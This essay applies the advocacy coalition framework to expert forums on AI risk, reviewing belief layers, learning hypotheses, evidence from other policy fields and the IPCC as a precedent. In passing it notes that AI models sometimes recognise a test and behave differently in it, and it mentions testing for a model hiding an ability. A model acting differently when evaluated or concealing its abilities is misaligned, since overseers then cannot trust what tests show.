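# Learning between rival coalitions in expert forums on AI risk

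## How the advocacy coalition framework explains learning between rivals

The advocacy coalition framework (ACF) is a theory of how public policy changes over a decade or more. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created it in the 1980s, partly because they thought their colleagues paid too little attention to scientific and technical information in politics. They argued that people with similar beliefs about a policy problem band together and compete with other groups to turn those beliefs into policy. They also predicted that members of rival groups learn from each other mainly in prestigious forums that run on professional norms, when the conflict between them is moderate and they can study the question in dispute.

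The dispute over artificial intelligence is a hard test of that prediction. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, how that danger compares with the harm AI already does, and what governments should do about either. Since 2023, politicians, scientists and international bodies have set up several forums where experts discuss these questions, including invitation-only sessions in the US Senate, dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, an international scientific report and a United Nations panel. It is much harder to establish whether anyone's opinion changed than to find out who attended, and the answer depends on which opinions one examines.

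### Coalitions and how their members think

ACF scholars study policy subsystems, each made up of a topic, a territory, and the people who actively try to influence policy on that topic there. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt include officials, companies, nonprofits, journalists and scientists among these people. The framework therefore treats researchers who give advice as participants with their own beliefs, not as a separate class of neutral suppliers of facts. An advocacy coalition is a group of participants who share policy core beliefs (basic positions on the policy area) and coordinate their behaviour to a nontrivial degree. This coordination ranges from little more than exchanging information to drawing up and carrying out joint plans. Studies usually find one to five coalitions in a subsystem.

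Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith assume that coalition members are boundedly rational, an idea they took from the economist Herbert Simon. People pursue goals but cannot process all the information they receive, so they filter it through their existing beliefs. They quickly accept a study that fits those beliefs and look for mistakes in one that does not. As a result, two well-informed opponents can read the same evidence and each feel that it confirms their own view.

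The devil shift is the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith trace it to a finding from the psychology of decisions, that people remember losses better than gains. A campaigner who has won three votes and lost two will dwell on the two losses and on whoever inflicted them. This helps hold a coalition together, because members who overrate the threat from the other side also overrate the danger of doing nothing. It also hinders learning, since few people weigh an argument carefully when they think the speaker is acting in bad faith. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) argues that emotions also shape coalition membership, often before people's beliefs align or independently of those beliefs. If so, a forum that supplies only evidence will not address part of what attaches members to their coalition.

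### Three layers of belief

The framework divides beliefs into three layers, which differ in breadth and in how easily they change. The examples below show which layer some common positions on AI belong to.

| Layer | What it covers | How readily it changes | Examples from AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core beliefs | General values and views of human nature, across all policy areas | Almost never | How much the interests of future generations count; whether concentrated private power is a danger in itself |
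| Policy core beliefs | Basic positions on one policy area | Rarely | How serious AI risk is overall; whether governments or companies should decide which systems to build |
| Secondary beliefs | Particular causes, pieces of evidence or policy instruments | First | Whether current chatbots give a novice real help in making a pathogen; whether one kind of safety test is reliable |

Weible and Nohrstedt treat the parts of a policy that span a whole subsystem as its core, and the parts that are technical or concern only a portion of the subsystem as secondary. The framework also sorts beliefs by scope, and Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith placed beliefs about the overall seriousness of a problem in the policy core.

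A belief about the overall seriousness of AI risk has that kind of reach. A person who comes to believe that AI could kill most of humanity has reason to rethink licensing, the open release of models, export controls and research funding. A belief about one misuse route is much narrower. Someone who decides that chatbots add little to what a would-be bioterrorist could find in a library can still consider the overall risk grave because of cyberattacks or loss of control, and someone who decides that they add a great deal can still think that filters and controls on DNA synthesis would deal with the problem. Confidence in a particular test is also secondary, because a person who loses it can ask for a better test.

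A statement's layer is hard to tell from its form. The probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 belongs in the policy core, even though it is phrased as an empirical forecast, because it expresses the overall seriousness of the problem as a number. A forecast of when AI will manage a specified task is secondary, but it may still be a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger dispute.

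This sorting matters because ACF scholars expect people to give up secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in their policy core. Suppose a sceptic attends a series of meetings and accepts that one misuse route is real, but still thinks the general alarm about AI is overblown. By the framework's standard, that is a success and about as much as anyone should expect. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith never expected forums to persuade the sceptic to share the general alarm as well.

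### What counts as learning

Policy-oriented learning is a lasting change in thought or intended behaviour that comes from experience or new information and concerns policy beliefs. Cross-coalition learning occurs when members of one coalition learn in this way from dealing with a rival coalition. The new belief does not have to be true. A concession that someone makes at a forum and drops a month later does not count as learning, because the change did not last.

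Weible and Nohrstedt define learning broadly enough to include a better grasp of effective strategy, especially in analytic debates. By this definition, an advocate who leaves a forum with better rebuttals has learned something, even without moving any closer to the other side. Evidence of learning between rivals therefore has to concern the subject they dispute.

*Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems* (Weible, 2008) distinguishes learning from two other uses of expert information. In political use, people cite research to defend a decision they have already made or to attack an opponent. In instrumental use, findings directly inform a decision. A government can therefore adopt a forum's recommendation without any participant changing their beliefs. In this account, a single report seldom changes a political actor's mind, and learning happens slowly as research accumulates. This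 should lower expectations of any single meeting or publication on AI.

### The five learning hypotheses

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith proposed five hypotheses about learning across belief systems. All five name conditions that make learning more likely but do not guarantee it.

Learning is most likely, according to the hypothesis on conflict, when there is an intermediate level of informed conflict between two coalitions. When conflict is low, the rivals have more pressing business and ignore each other. As it rises, each side begins to see the other's claims as a threat, so it reads them and has to answer them. Past some point the threat is so great that people only defend their position and try to refute the opponent. Weible and Nohrstedt describe the relationship as an inverted quadratic. With *L* for learning and *C* for conflict, the simplest curve of that shape is

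*L* = *a* + *bC* − *cC*², where *b* and *c* are positive,

and learning peaks at *C* = *b*/2*c*.

The formula gives only the shape of the relationship between conflict and learning, because conflict has no natural unit and the location of the peak is unknown. An analyst who finds no learning can always decide afterwards that the conflict must have been too weak or too strong, so analysts need to judge the level of conflict on separate evidence. Weible provides some markers. In a collaborative subsystem, where conflict is intermediate, the coalitions disagree but still agree enough to cooperate. In an adversarial one, they compete, share few beliefs, and use expert information mainly to mobilise allies and argue with opponents. Any learning there takes place within each coalition.

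The hypothesis on conflict has two conditions. First, both coalitions need the technical resources to take part in the debate. In AI, a university group or civil-rights organisation often lacks the computing power and access to unreleased models that a developer has. Second, at least one side's secondary beliefs must be in dispute. They can clash either with the other side's core beliefs or with secondary beliefs that matter to it. A proposal to regulate only AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would meet the second condition. For someone worried about catastrophe, support for the threshold is a secondary belief about policy instruments. For someone worried about discrimination, the threshold touches a core belief, because a small, cheap program that wrongly flags welfare claimants would escape the rule. The person worried about catastrophe could learn from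 the other that the threshold needs a companion rule about uses, without giving up any core belief. A debate over whether extinction or discrimination matters more is a conflict between core beliefs, and the framework gives little reason to expect learning from it.

A second hypothesis is that learning is most likely in a forum that is prestigious enough to force professionals from different coalitions to take part, and where professional norms dominate. Advocates would often rather talk to their allies, but they will attend a prestigious forum if staying away means that a rival shapes an influential conclusion. Professional norms then affect how participants treat evidence, because professionals with similar analytical training share standards for judging claims, and a scientist who dismisses good evidence in front of respected peers damages their own reputation. A venue can easily have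 prestige without strong professional norms, or the reverse. A hearing before a national legislature has prestige, but witnesses there may speak mainly to voters. A small technical workshop may have excellent norms but attract only people who already want to attend.

Problems with accepted quantitative data and theory are more conducive to learning than problems where data and theory are qualitative, subjective or missing. Analytical tractability is the extent to which data and theory that both sides accept can settle a question. It affects learning because people have bounded rationality. When evidence is thin, they fill the gaps with what they already believe, and each side can dismiss the other's figures as the product of a bad method. Agreed measurements leave less room for that. A precise number does not make a question tractable if only one side trusts the test that produced it.

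Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected more learning about natural systems than about purely social or political ones, because many of the critical variables in natural systems are not active strategists and controlled experiments are more feasible. A company, by contrast, may change its conduct in response to a prediction about it. AI does not fit neatly into either category. Researchers can copy a model, run it thousands of times and vary one condition at a time, which few social scientists can do with their subjects. But the risk from a model also depends on developers, governments and attackers, who react to each other and to published research. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so even laboratory experiments cannot be assumed free of strategic behaviour.

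The remaining hypothesis concerns policy brokers, whose main aim is to keep political conflict within acceptable limits and reach a reasonable solution. Even when technical information does not change the opposing coalition's views, it can have important effects on policy, at least in the short run, by changing the views of brokers. Brokers have less invested in either side's position, so they are less likely to resist the same evidence. They may also learn before the coalitions do and later help the coalitions learn from each other. Weible and Nohrstedt stress that brokers are identified by their behavior rather than their job title. In AI policy, likely candidates include legislators without a fixed position, civil servants and the chairs of scientific assessments. A forum that persuades such people may have a considerable effect on the law without producing any learning between rivals.

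The hypotheses are still open to dispute. Tests in other policy areas have given mixed results, and Gerlak, Heikkila and Weible describe the framework's research on learning as stagnant. *Assessing the Past and Planning the Future*, by Ingold, Nohrstedt and Weible, sets out to revise the learning hypotheses. Researchers still actively use the framework as a whole, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) collects eleven case studies from around the world.

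### Open, closed and professionalized forums

Jenkins-Smith divided forums by their rules of participation. An open forum admits anyone with an interest in the issue. Participants have no common training and often no shared idea of what counts as a good argument, so a weak claim can survive if it pleases one side's supporters. In a closed forum, a gatekeeper restricts who may take part. Agreement may come easily there, perhaps because the gatekeeper left out the people who would have objected. A professionalized forum admits people for their expertise, and they argue by shared professional norms of evidence. Jenkins-Smith expected this type to produce the most learning between coalitions.

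"Closed" in this sense refers to who may take part, not whether the press may watch. A televised hearing is closed if the chair picks every witness. A scientific panel can be professionalized whether it keeps journalists out of its meetings or publishes every draft and reviewer's comment. Secrecy may have separate effects, since people perhaps concede a point more readily without an audience.

Fischer and Leifeld (2015), in *Policy forums*, reserve the term "forum" for bodies that have a defined membership, meet repeatedly, include diverse participants and do not campaign for a single interest. That excludes one-off conferences and open consultations. In their account, people join forums to trade resources. At the World Economic Forum, for example, scientists lend expertise and credibility and gain visibility, while companies pay for the event and gain access to decision makers. Everyone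 can benefit from such an exchange without revising their beliefs, so attendance alone does not show that rivals are learning from each other.

### The camps in AI policy

Two camps dominate most accounts of the AI dispute. The catastrophic-risk camp gives priority to severe or irreversible harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Its best-known members are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The AI ethics camp gives priority to present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and concentrated corporate power. Its prominent members include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. Many people belong to neither camp. Some researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think the fear of losing control is far-fetched, many investors worry chiefly that regulation will slow a useful technology, and some security officials care most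 about staying ahead of rival states. The leading AI companies are hard to place because several of their chief executives have warned of catastrophe while racing to build the systems that they say could cause it.

"Camp" is a deliberately looser word than "coalition". It implies shared priorities but not necessarily coordination. The caution is warranted because AI policy is young, and Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith had in mind disputes in which allies and opponents stay much the same for a decade or so. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, give three signs of a subsystem that is still forming: the issue or its framing is new, there is little or no policy on it, and nobody is sure which jurisdiction should handle it. They treat maturity as a matter of degree. AI no longer fits the description completely, since the European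 Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the division of labour between states, national governments and international bodies remains unclear.

In a new policy field, Ingold and colleagues expect beliefs to be fluid and fragmented. A person's policy core beliefs may not fit with the instruments they prefer, people who agree on the core may disagree on the details, and cooperation can be as strong across belief groups as within them. They also say that policy core beliefs are easier to identify than secondary ones, partly because people can copy them from neighbouring, older fields. Something similar seems to have happened with AI. The ethics camp took much from civil-rights and privacy campaigns, and the catastrophic-risk camp often reasons by analogy with nuclear and biological weapons.

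All this makes learning harder to recognise. An expert who adopts a position on safety testing may be forming a first opinion rather than changing an old one. People from both camps may back the same bill because it suits them both, without changing their beliefs. The boundary between policy core and secondary beliefs, already difficult to draw in older subsystems, is less certain here. ACF scholars recommend watching a subsystem for ten years or more, but most of the AI forums began in 2023 or later, so any finding that a change of belief has lasted is provisional.

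### Six questions for each case

One can turn the hypotheses into six questions to ask about any forum on AI risk. A case counts against the framework if the favourable conditions were present and nobody changed their views, or if rivals learned from each other without those conditions. Because the hypotheses concern likelihoods, no single case can refute them, and the pattern across several cases is stronger evidence.

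- Were true rivals present? Participants have to differ in their policy core beliefs about AI. A difference of nationality, employer or academic discipline is not enough.
- Was the venue prestigious? The sign to look for is the attendance of people who would have preferred to stay away but could not afford to.
- Did professional norms rule? This depends on whether the organisers admitted people for their expertise, and whether participants had to support claims with evidence and answer criticism.
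- Was conflict moderate? Rivals should have taken each other's arguments seriously and still have been able to cooperate on something, and both should have had the technical means to take part.
- Was the question tractable? Both sides need to accept the same data and theory, and it helps if they can run experiments on something that does not react strategically.
- Did a secondary belief change and last? The best evidence is a record of what the same person believed before the forum, just after it and some time later. A signature on a joint text is much weaker evidence, and a change in a broker's views belongs in a separate column.

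## How belief change is measured, and what tests outside AI found

Researchers usually begin studying a policy forum after it has started or ended, so they seldom know what its members believed beforehand. Instead, they ask members to recall their earlier beliefs, or they infer beliefs from documents and from who talks to whom. These methods measure different things, which explains some of the disagreement between studies. Most people say they learned something when asked, but evidence from what people write and whom they consult is more mixed.

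### Asking participants

The most direct way to measure belief change is to ask the same people the same questions before and after a forum. This shows which beliefs changed and in what direction without relying on anyone's memory, but not why they changed, since other things happen between the two surveys. Some of the change is also noise, because a person who hesitates between two points on a scale may pick a different one on a different day. Participants who thought the forum was a waste of time are also less likely to fill in the second survey.

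It is cheaper to survey people once and ask whether their views have changed, but the wording of the question matters. If a survey asks only about change, someone who leaves a debate more certain of their old opinion will look unchanged. In 2015 and 2017, Gerlak and colleagues surveyed people involved in Colorado's dispute over hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas, and asked how far they had changed or reinforced their beliefs.

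People's memories of how their views changed can understate or overstate the change. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. But those who have spent years in a process meant to teach them something may say they learned because that seems the right answer.

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from marine aquaculture, the farming of fish and shellfish at sea. Aquaculture is controversial in the United States because of its effects on wild stocks and coastal waters. Officials, fish farmers, scientists and environmentalists meet in local partnerships to advise on how to regulate it. Leach and colleagues (2014) surveyed 121 participants in ten of these partnerships and found that 56% to 87% had learned something, depending on whether the measure was a changed belief or new knowledge.

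Vince's (2010) master's thesis, *Learning and Belief Change in a Collaborative Policy Subsystem*, used data on nine partnerships from the same project and gives the wording behind such figures. The two questions were whether people had changed their professional opinion on any scientific or technical issue in marine aquaculture, at least partly through taking part, and whether they had changed their opinion on any significant policy issue. Vince counted a yes to either as belief change, and 61 of 110 respondents (55%) gave at least one. The share ranged from 30% in a Florida working group to 78% in a Maryland council.

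This is a low bar, because one changed opinion on any issue, possibly over several years, is enough. A fish farmer persuaded by another fish farmer counts the same as one persuaded by an environmentalist. Vince also acknowledges that the partnership may have been only a secondary cause. The 55% therefore shows that people in these forums saw themselves as able to change their minds, but it does not measure how much rivals learned from each other.

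Vince then looked for what predicted a change of opinion. Three perceptions did:

- A one-point rise in how well participants thought someone facilitated the discussions, on a scale from −2 to +2, multiplied the odds of belief change by 3.3.
- A one-point rise in the belief that everyone would suffer from a deadlock multiplied them by 2.7.
- A one-point rise in how serious a problem they considered the lack of good science multiplied them by 1.5.

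Trust in the other participants predicted a better general understanding of aquaculture but not a change of opinion.

The result on science seems to count against the framework's hypothesis that people learn more where accepted data exist. Leach and colleagues similarly found that participants gained more knowledge when the available science was uncertain. One explanation is that people have less left to learn once the science is settled. Vince suggests that participants learned as the partnership cleared up the uncertainty. These findings make the hypothesis less obvious but don't refute it, because neither study shows that rivals settle disputes more easily when the evidence is poor.

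Leach and colleagues also found that people who gained new knowledge were more likely to change their opinions, which counts against the idea that new information mostly hardens existing views. *Diversity, Trust, and Social Learning in Collaborative Governance* (Leach, Kim and Siddiki, 2017), a later analysis of ten aquaculture partnerships, separated gains in knowledge from improvements in relationships. Relationships improved more in groups with diverse beliefs and less in groups with diverse affiliations. Diversity of belief improved both relationships and knowledge more where trust was high.

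Vince's attempt to test the effect of conflict failed because the variables that described whole partnerships, including the level of conflict in each, overlapped so heavily that Vince had to drop all but one. The hundred respondents were enough for comparing individuals, but they belonged to only nine forums, and testing what makes forums work requires many more. A study of AI would face the same problem, since there are fewer than nine major expert forums on AI risk.

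Koebele (2017), in *Linking Policy-Oriented Learning to Policy Change in Collaborative Environmental Governance Processes*, had the same difficulty in Colorado, where more than 300 people from the state's river basins and the Denver area sat on "roundtables" that helped write its first water plan. Koebele interviewed 40 participants in the process, then surveyed the 341 roundtable members, of whom 111 replied. Koebele measured learning by how strongly members agreed with five statements, such as that they better understood water law or other stakeholders' values. The average score was 6.2 out of 10.

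People who liked collaboration scored higher on learning, as did people who said their group decided by consensus, met face to face, welcomed different kinds of information and left time to deliberate. Those four group features were so closely correlated that Koebele merged them into one variable, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The full model explained about a fifth of the variation in learning.

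None of the five statements is about changing a belief. A farmer can come to understand a city's case for more water and still think it wrong. Koebele warns that some respondents probably gave the socially desirable answer, since the replies about learning clustered at the positive end. The finding about people who like collaboration is also hard to interpret, because the survey measured that preference after years of meetings. People who learned a lot may have come to like collaboration as a result.

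Interviews are slower, but an interviewer can ask which belief changed and what changed it. In *Policy-Oriented Learning Among National Forest Stakeholders in the Pacific Northwest*, Lange (2016) interviewed 20 people long involved in a bitter dispute over logging and conservation. Lange asked how their views had changed since a 1994 federal plan that tried to resolve the dispute, and sorted the changes by layer of belief. Sixteen of the 20 had revised at least one belief. The percentages in the thesis imply that 14 people revised a secondary belief, seven revised a policy core belief and five did both. This fits the framework's prediction that secondary beliefs change more often than policy core beliefs.

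Most people attributed changes in their beliefs to efforts to resolve the conflict, experience of how the plan worked in practice, or the environmental and social conditions they saw around them. Scientific information was not a major influence, even though the plan had generated a great deal of research. The evidence is thin because 20 people were recalling two decades of their own opinions, and the interviewer had to judge which layer each opinion belonged to.

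### Reading what people wrote

Documents don't rely on memory, because people wrote them at the time. Researchers code them by listing beliefs and rules for recognising them, then marking where each submission, speech or position paper supports or rejects a belief. Usually two people code some of the same documents separately to check that they agree. Comparing the same author's texts over several years shows when a position changed.

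The weakness is that organisations write to influence their readers. A company that stops opposing a carbon tax in its submissions may have changed its mind, or it may have realised it would lose the vote and decided to ask for exemptions instead.

Discourse network analysis extends this method to relations between speakers. Coders go through newspaper articles or parliamentary hearings and record who made each claim and who agreed or disagreed with it. Software then links speakers who take the same position on the same claim, so coalitions show up as clusters. If a scientist starts endorsing claims that only the opposing cluster used to make, new links appear between the two clusters. But the method captures only what people say in public and what journalists choose to print. A person may drop out of a cluster because they changed their mind or because reporters stopped quoting them.

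For a scientific assessment, researchers can sometimes compare successive drafts with reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. This is the most precise way to trace influence on a text, since it can link a particular criticism to a particular change of wording. It is much weaker evidence of a change in belief. Authors may soften a sentence because a reviewer convinced them, or because they are tired of arguing and want the report finished.

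### Who takes advice from whom

Another approach is to ask organisations where they get advice, on the reasoning that those that never consult a rival are unlikely to learn from one. Wagner and Ylä-Anttila (2018), in *Can policy forums overcome echo chamber effects by enabling policy learning*, identified 57 organisations that mattered in Ireland's climate policy debate and surveyed 52 of them in late 2013. Each organisation rated 26 policy ideas on a five-point scale and named the organisations that gave it reliable advice, those it regularly cooperated with and those whose forums it attended.

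They analysed the answers with an exponential random graph model, which estimates what makes links in a network more or less likely. The model gives the probability of observing a particular network *y* as

*P*(*y*) ∝ exp(*θ*₁*g*₁(*y*) + *θ*₂*g*₂(*y*) + …),

where each *g* measures some feature of the network, such as how many advice links join organisations with similar beliefs, and each *θ* is the weight of that feature. A positive weight on shared forums would mean that two organisations become more likely to exchange advice with every additional forum they both attend, when the other features stay the same.

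Organisations were clearly more likely to take advice from those with similar beliefs, but meeting at forums made no detectable difference in either direction. Wagner and Ylä-Anttila conclude that organisations tend not to take advice from those they meet at forums, which is slightly stronger than their result, because the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lack of opportunity does not explain this result, since organisations with almost the full range of views met at the eight best-attended forums. However, fewer than half of the organisations attended any forum.

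This is a weak test of the hypothesis about professionalized forums. The survey defined a forum as any public or advisory meeting where groups exchanged ideas on climate policy, and had no questions about prestige or professional norms. The model also controlled for regular cooperation. If organisations met at a forum, began to cooperate and then took each other's advice, some of the forum's effect would have been counted as an effect of cooperation.

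*On the Acoustics of Policy Learning* (Malkamäki, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) applied the same kind of model to tree plantations in South Africa and reached a different result. The more forums two organisations shared, the more likely they were to exchange information, including with partners they trusted. The difference may come from the country or the industry, but the two studies also measured different things. An environmental group may exchange data with a timber company that it would not ask for advice. Malkamäki and colleagues also found strong echo chambers and warn that shared forums may not break them up when many of the forums are polarised.

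Wagner and Ylä-Anttila acknowledge that a single survey cannot show whether agreement leads organisations to consult each other or results from it, which takes repeated measurement. In *The conditions for policy-oriented learning*, Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila designed a study of Finnish climate policy with two rounds of data on the same organisations. They look at pairs of organisations and separate communication within a coalition from communication between coalitions. Earlier studies had mostly combined the two, which can lead a researcher to mistake allies growing closer in their beliefs for rivals learning from each other.

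The longest recent test covers almost two decades of Swiss climate policy. In *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, Kammerer and Ingold (2025) used surveys from about 2004, 2010 and 2021 and the texts that organisations submitted to public consultations in 2004, 2009 and 2022. They found that organisations with similar beliefs tended to coordinate later, and that organisations that coordinated tended to develop similar beliefs later. Their model estimated both effects at once.

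More surprisingly, coordination also brought policy core beliefs closer together, which the framework expects to change only rarely. Kammerer and Ingold suggest that organisations that negotiate over secondary matters for years may gradually align on the core too. If so, technical talks could achieve more than Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought, but slowly. However, the subjects were organisations, and an organisation's beliefs can change when it replaces its director. Coordination is also a much closer relationship than sitting in the same forum, and much of it happens between allies.

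### Scientists who test their disagreements together

All of these forums dealt with policy, where participants have money and constituents to think about. Adversarial collaborations come closer to the framework's ideal conditions. In these, scientists with conflicting theories design and run a study together, often with a neutral arbiter. They share professional norms and have to agree on a method before they see the results. Forecasting researchers have also used the format on AI risk.

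For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 researchers from 18 adversarial collaborations and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so a yes could refer to the opponent.

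No participant said that the results favoured the other side's theory, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. More often, participants worked out when each theory held. One remarked that people rarely change their minds but "just open them a little wider". In the framework's terms, this looks like a change in secondary beliefs, because a researcher keeps the theory but gives up the claim that it applies everywhere.

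These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Every respondent came from a finished or nearly finished project, so the sample leaves out researchers who fell out and gave up. Isch and colleagues did not measure anyone's beliefs at the start, and they recommend that future studies survey participants before and after. Even in these favourable conditions, only about a third of scientists gave a plain yes, so a few days of discussion about AI should not be expected to do better.

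Reviews of the wider literature do not settle the matter. In *Themes and Variations*, Weible, Sabatier and McQueen (2009) looked at 80 applications of the framework over nearly 20 years and reported that its hypotheses tended to be confirmed, but still had questions about when rival coalitions learn from each other. In a chapter on the framework, the political scientist Keith Dowding considers most of its hypotheses fairly trivial and finds little empirical confirmation for them.

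### Why AI makes measurement harder

AI changes much more from one year to the next than a river basin or a fish farm does. Between two meetings of a forum, a company may release a model that can do something half the participants thought was years away. They will change their minds, and so will everyone else who follows the field, whether or not they have ever met an opponent. A survey before and after the forum would record a large change of belief, which the organisers might wrongly attribute to the forum.

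The meaning of a question can also change over time. Suppose an expert says in January that current chatbots give a novice no real help in making a pathogen, and says in December that they do. The expert may have learned something, or their opinion of each model may have stayed the same while "current chatbots" came to mean different systems.

A comparison group solves the first problem. For example, a forum might bring AI sceptics together with people who fear a catastrophe. Before it starts, the sceptics rate the danger from one misuse route at an average of 30 on a 100-point scale. Six months later, their average is 45. The comparison group, made up of similar sceptics who did not attend, answers the same question on the same dates.

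| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the forum | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| Comparable sceptics outside it | 30 | 42 | +12 |

The outsiders show what would probably have happened without the forum. The estimated effect is therefore

(45 − 30) − (42 − 30) = 3 points.

Most of the 15-point change came from events that affected everyone. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups' views would have shifted by the same amount if the forum had never met. That may be false if the people who accepted the invitation were more open-minded to begin with. The comparison can also understate the effect. If the forum publishes an influential report and outsiders read it, their views shift too, and the gap between the groups shrinks.

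Even a sound estimate of 3 points may be due to chance when the groups are small. Suppose each group has 20 people and individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference is then 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 4.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to +12. A researcher would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points. With 20 in each, the effect would have to be around 13 points for the same chance of detection. Researchers can narrow the interval by averaging several questions about the same belief or by pooling results from several forums, but a single meeting of 20 experts will reveal only large effects.

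### The least that a convincing study would need

A study that could detect a change in secondary beliefs at an AI forum would start with a private baseline. Participants would answer the study's questions before they saw the agenda or any briefing papers, and someone independent of the organisers would hold the answers under code numbers. Privacy matters because experts with a public reputation may otherwise give the answer their allies expect, and may find it harder to change position later if everyone knows where they started.

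The organisers would put the same questions to matched outsiders at the same time. Each participant needs at least one counterpart from the same camp who has similar expertise, gave similar answers at the baseline and follows AI about as closely. If more experts are willing to attend than there are seats, the organisers could do better than matching by drawing lots to decide who attends.

The questions have to cover different layers of belief and stay the same throughout. A secondary item might ask whether a named model, as released on a given date, gives a novice real help with a specific step in making a pathogen. Another might ask whether a specified test would catch a model that was hiding an ability. Policy core items would ask how serious AI risk is overall and who should decide which systems companies may build. If learning works as the framework predicts, participants' secondary answers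 will shift relative to the outsiders', while their policy core answers will hardly change. A few deep core questions are worth including as a check, because if those answers shift as much as the secondary ones, people have probably changed how they use the scale.

Each camp should be analysed separately. If the camps are the same size, and sceptics move up by 10 points while worried experts move down by 10, the gap between them shrinks by 20 points but the overall average does not change. It also helps to ask people who changed their answers what persuaded them, and whether it came from an ally or an opponent.

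Finally, both groups should answer again just after the forum and once more at least six months later. The first survey will pick up concessions that people made out of goodwill in the last session. Only the second can show whether they still hold the new belief after returning to colleagues who kept the old one.

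## Climate science and the IPCC as a precedent

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. Two United Nations agencies founded it in 1988 (Trenberth 2001, *The 2001 Assessment of Climate Change*), and it publishes a full set of reports every five to eight years. It is the obvious precedent for expert assessment of AI, and the UN modelled its own AI panel partly on it. It has also existed long enough to allow the ten years of observation that ACF scholars recommend. Several scientists who doubted the mainstream view served as IPCC authors and testified to the US Congress before or after doing so, so we can check whether their views changed.

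### How the panel writes a report

Governments first agree on an outline. They and approved observer organisations then nominate experts. An elected committee, the bureau, picks the authors from these nominees and from other experts known for their publications. Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, each team should reflect the range of scientific views and include people from developing countries and newcomers to the process. Teams may also include people from industry and nonprofits, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet.

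IPCC authors write a first draft from the published literature and send it to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. They then send a second draft to experts and governments at the same time. Each chapter has review editors, who did not write it and help keep it balanced. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

IPCC authors also express uncertainty on a common scale. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The scale exposes disagreements that ordinary words hide. Two scientists may both say that humans "probably" caused most of the recent warming, but when they have to choose a term from the scale, they discover that one means 60% and the other 95%.

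Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, declaring them comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line (IPCC, 2024). They approve the summary for policymakers, the short document that most people read, line by line with the authors in the room. The IPCC (2014) said that the scientists have the last word on any change. This protects the summary from false additions but not from deletions, because approval requires consensus and a single government can block a sentence until the authors drop it.

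In April 2014, governments meeting in Berlin reviewed a summary section on international cooperation that the economist Robert Stavins had helped to write. He complained to the session's chairs that governments had deleted almost 75% of the text, in a letter he later published in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins 2014). A follow-up post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, explains that governments objected because the text clashed with their positions in the climate negotiations, and that they did not question its scientific validity. The full chapter kept the material. Such heavy cuts are unusual. Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared successive versions of the summaries and found that government review generally makes them longer. Governments also bargain over the outline, and De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, reports that some have opposed terms such as "fossil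 fuel".

Professional norms mostly govern the IPCC's drafting, expert review and choice of uncertainty terms, while governments bargain over the outline and the summary. Author selection involves both, since governments nominate many of the candidates.

### Three authors who disagreed

Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that carbon dioxide will cause little warming. Few scientists dispute that doubling the amount in the air would by itself warm the planet by about 1°C. Climate models predict more because warming changes water vapour and clouds in ways that add to it. Lindzen (1991) told Congress that water vapour might instead strongly dampen the warming. He later became a lead author of the chapter on physical processes in the IPCC's 2001 report. At a Senate hearing in May 2001, he cited different research than he had in 1991 but again argued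 that water vapour and clouds dampen warming and that models greatly exaggerate it (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2004).

Lindzen told the senators that authors usually settled their disagreements in a civilised way, but that IPCC coordinators pressed them to tone down criticism of the models. He also said that his chapter had set out many problems with how models treat clouds and water vapour. His co-authors may have learned something from him, but nobody recorded what they believed beforehand. He stayed in his own coalition. While still an IPCC author, he gave a briefing hosted by the Cooler Heads Coalition, an advocacy network, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Leading Climate Scientist Disputes Global Warming Theories*.

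John Christy, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, was a lead author of the same report's chapter on observed climate. The chapter included the "hockey stick", a graph of the past thousand years in which temperatures fall slightly for centuries and then rise sharply. The graph's creator was the lead author responsible for that section. In his congressional testimony, *Examining the Process concerning Climate Change Assessments*, Christy (2011) said he had asked this colleague at each meeting to include temperatures from a Greenland borehole, which suggested a warmer medieval period, but had failed to persuade him. A forum does not have strong professional norms if an author can judge both his own work and his critics' work.

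Christy's account of the episode grew harsher over time. In a May 2001 message, which he attached to the testimony, he accepted as much blame as anyone for the omission. In 2011, after hackers had released emails between climate scientists, he called the affair "sad and deceptive". Christy (2006) explained that the authors had called the 1990s only "likely" the warmest decade of the millennium because several still had considerable doubts. Their doubts thus affected the wording, although the graph drew far more attention than the caveat. Later reconstructions have supported the main finding that recent warmth is unusual.

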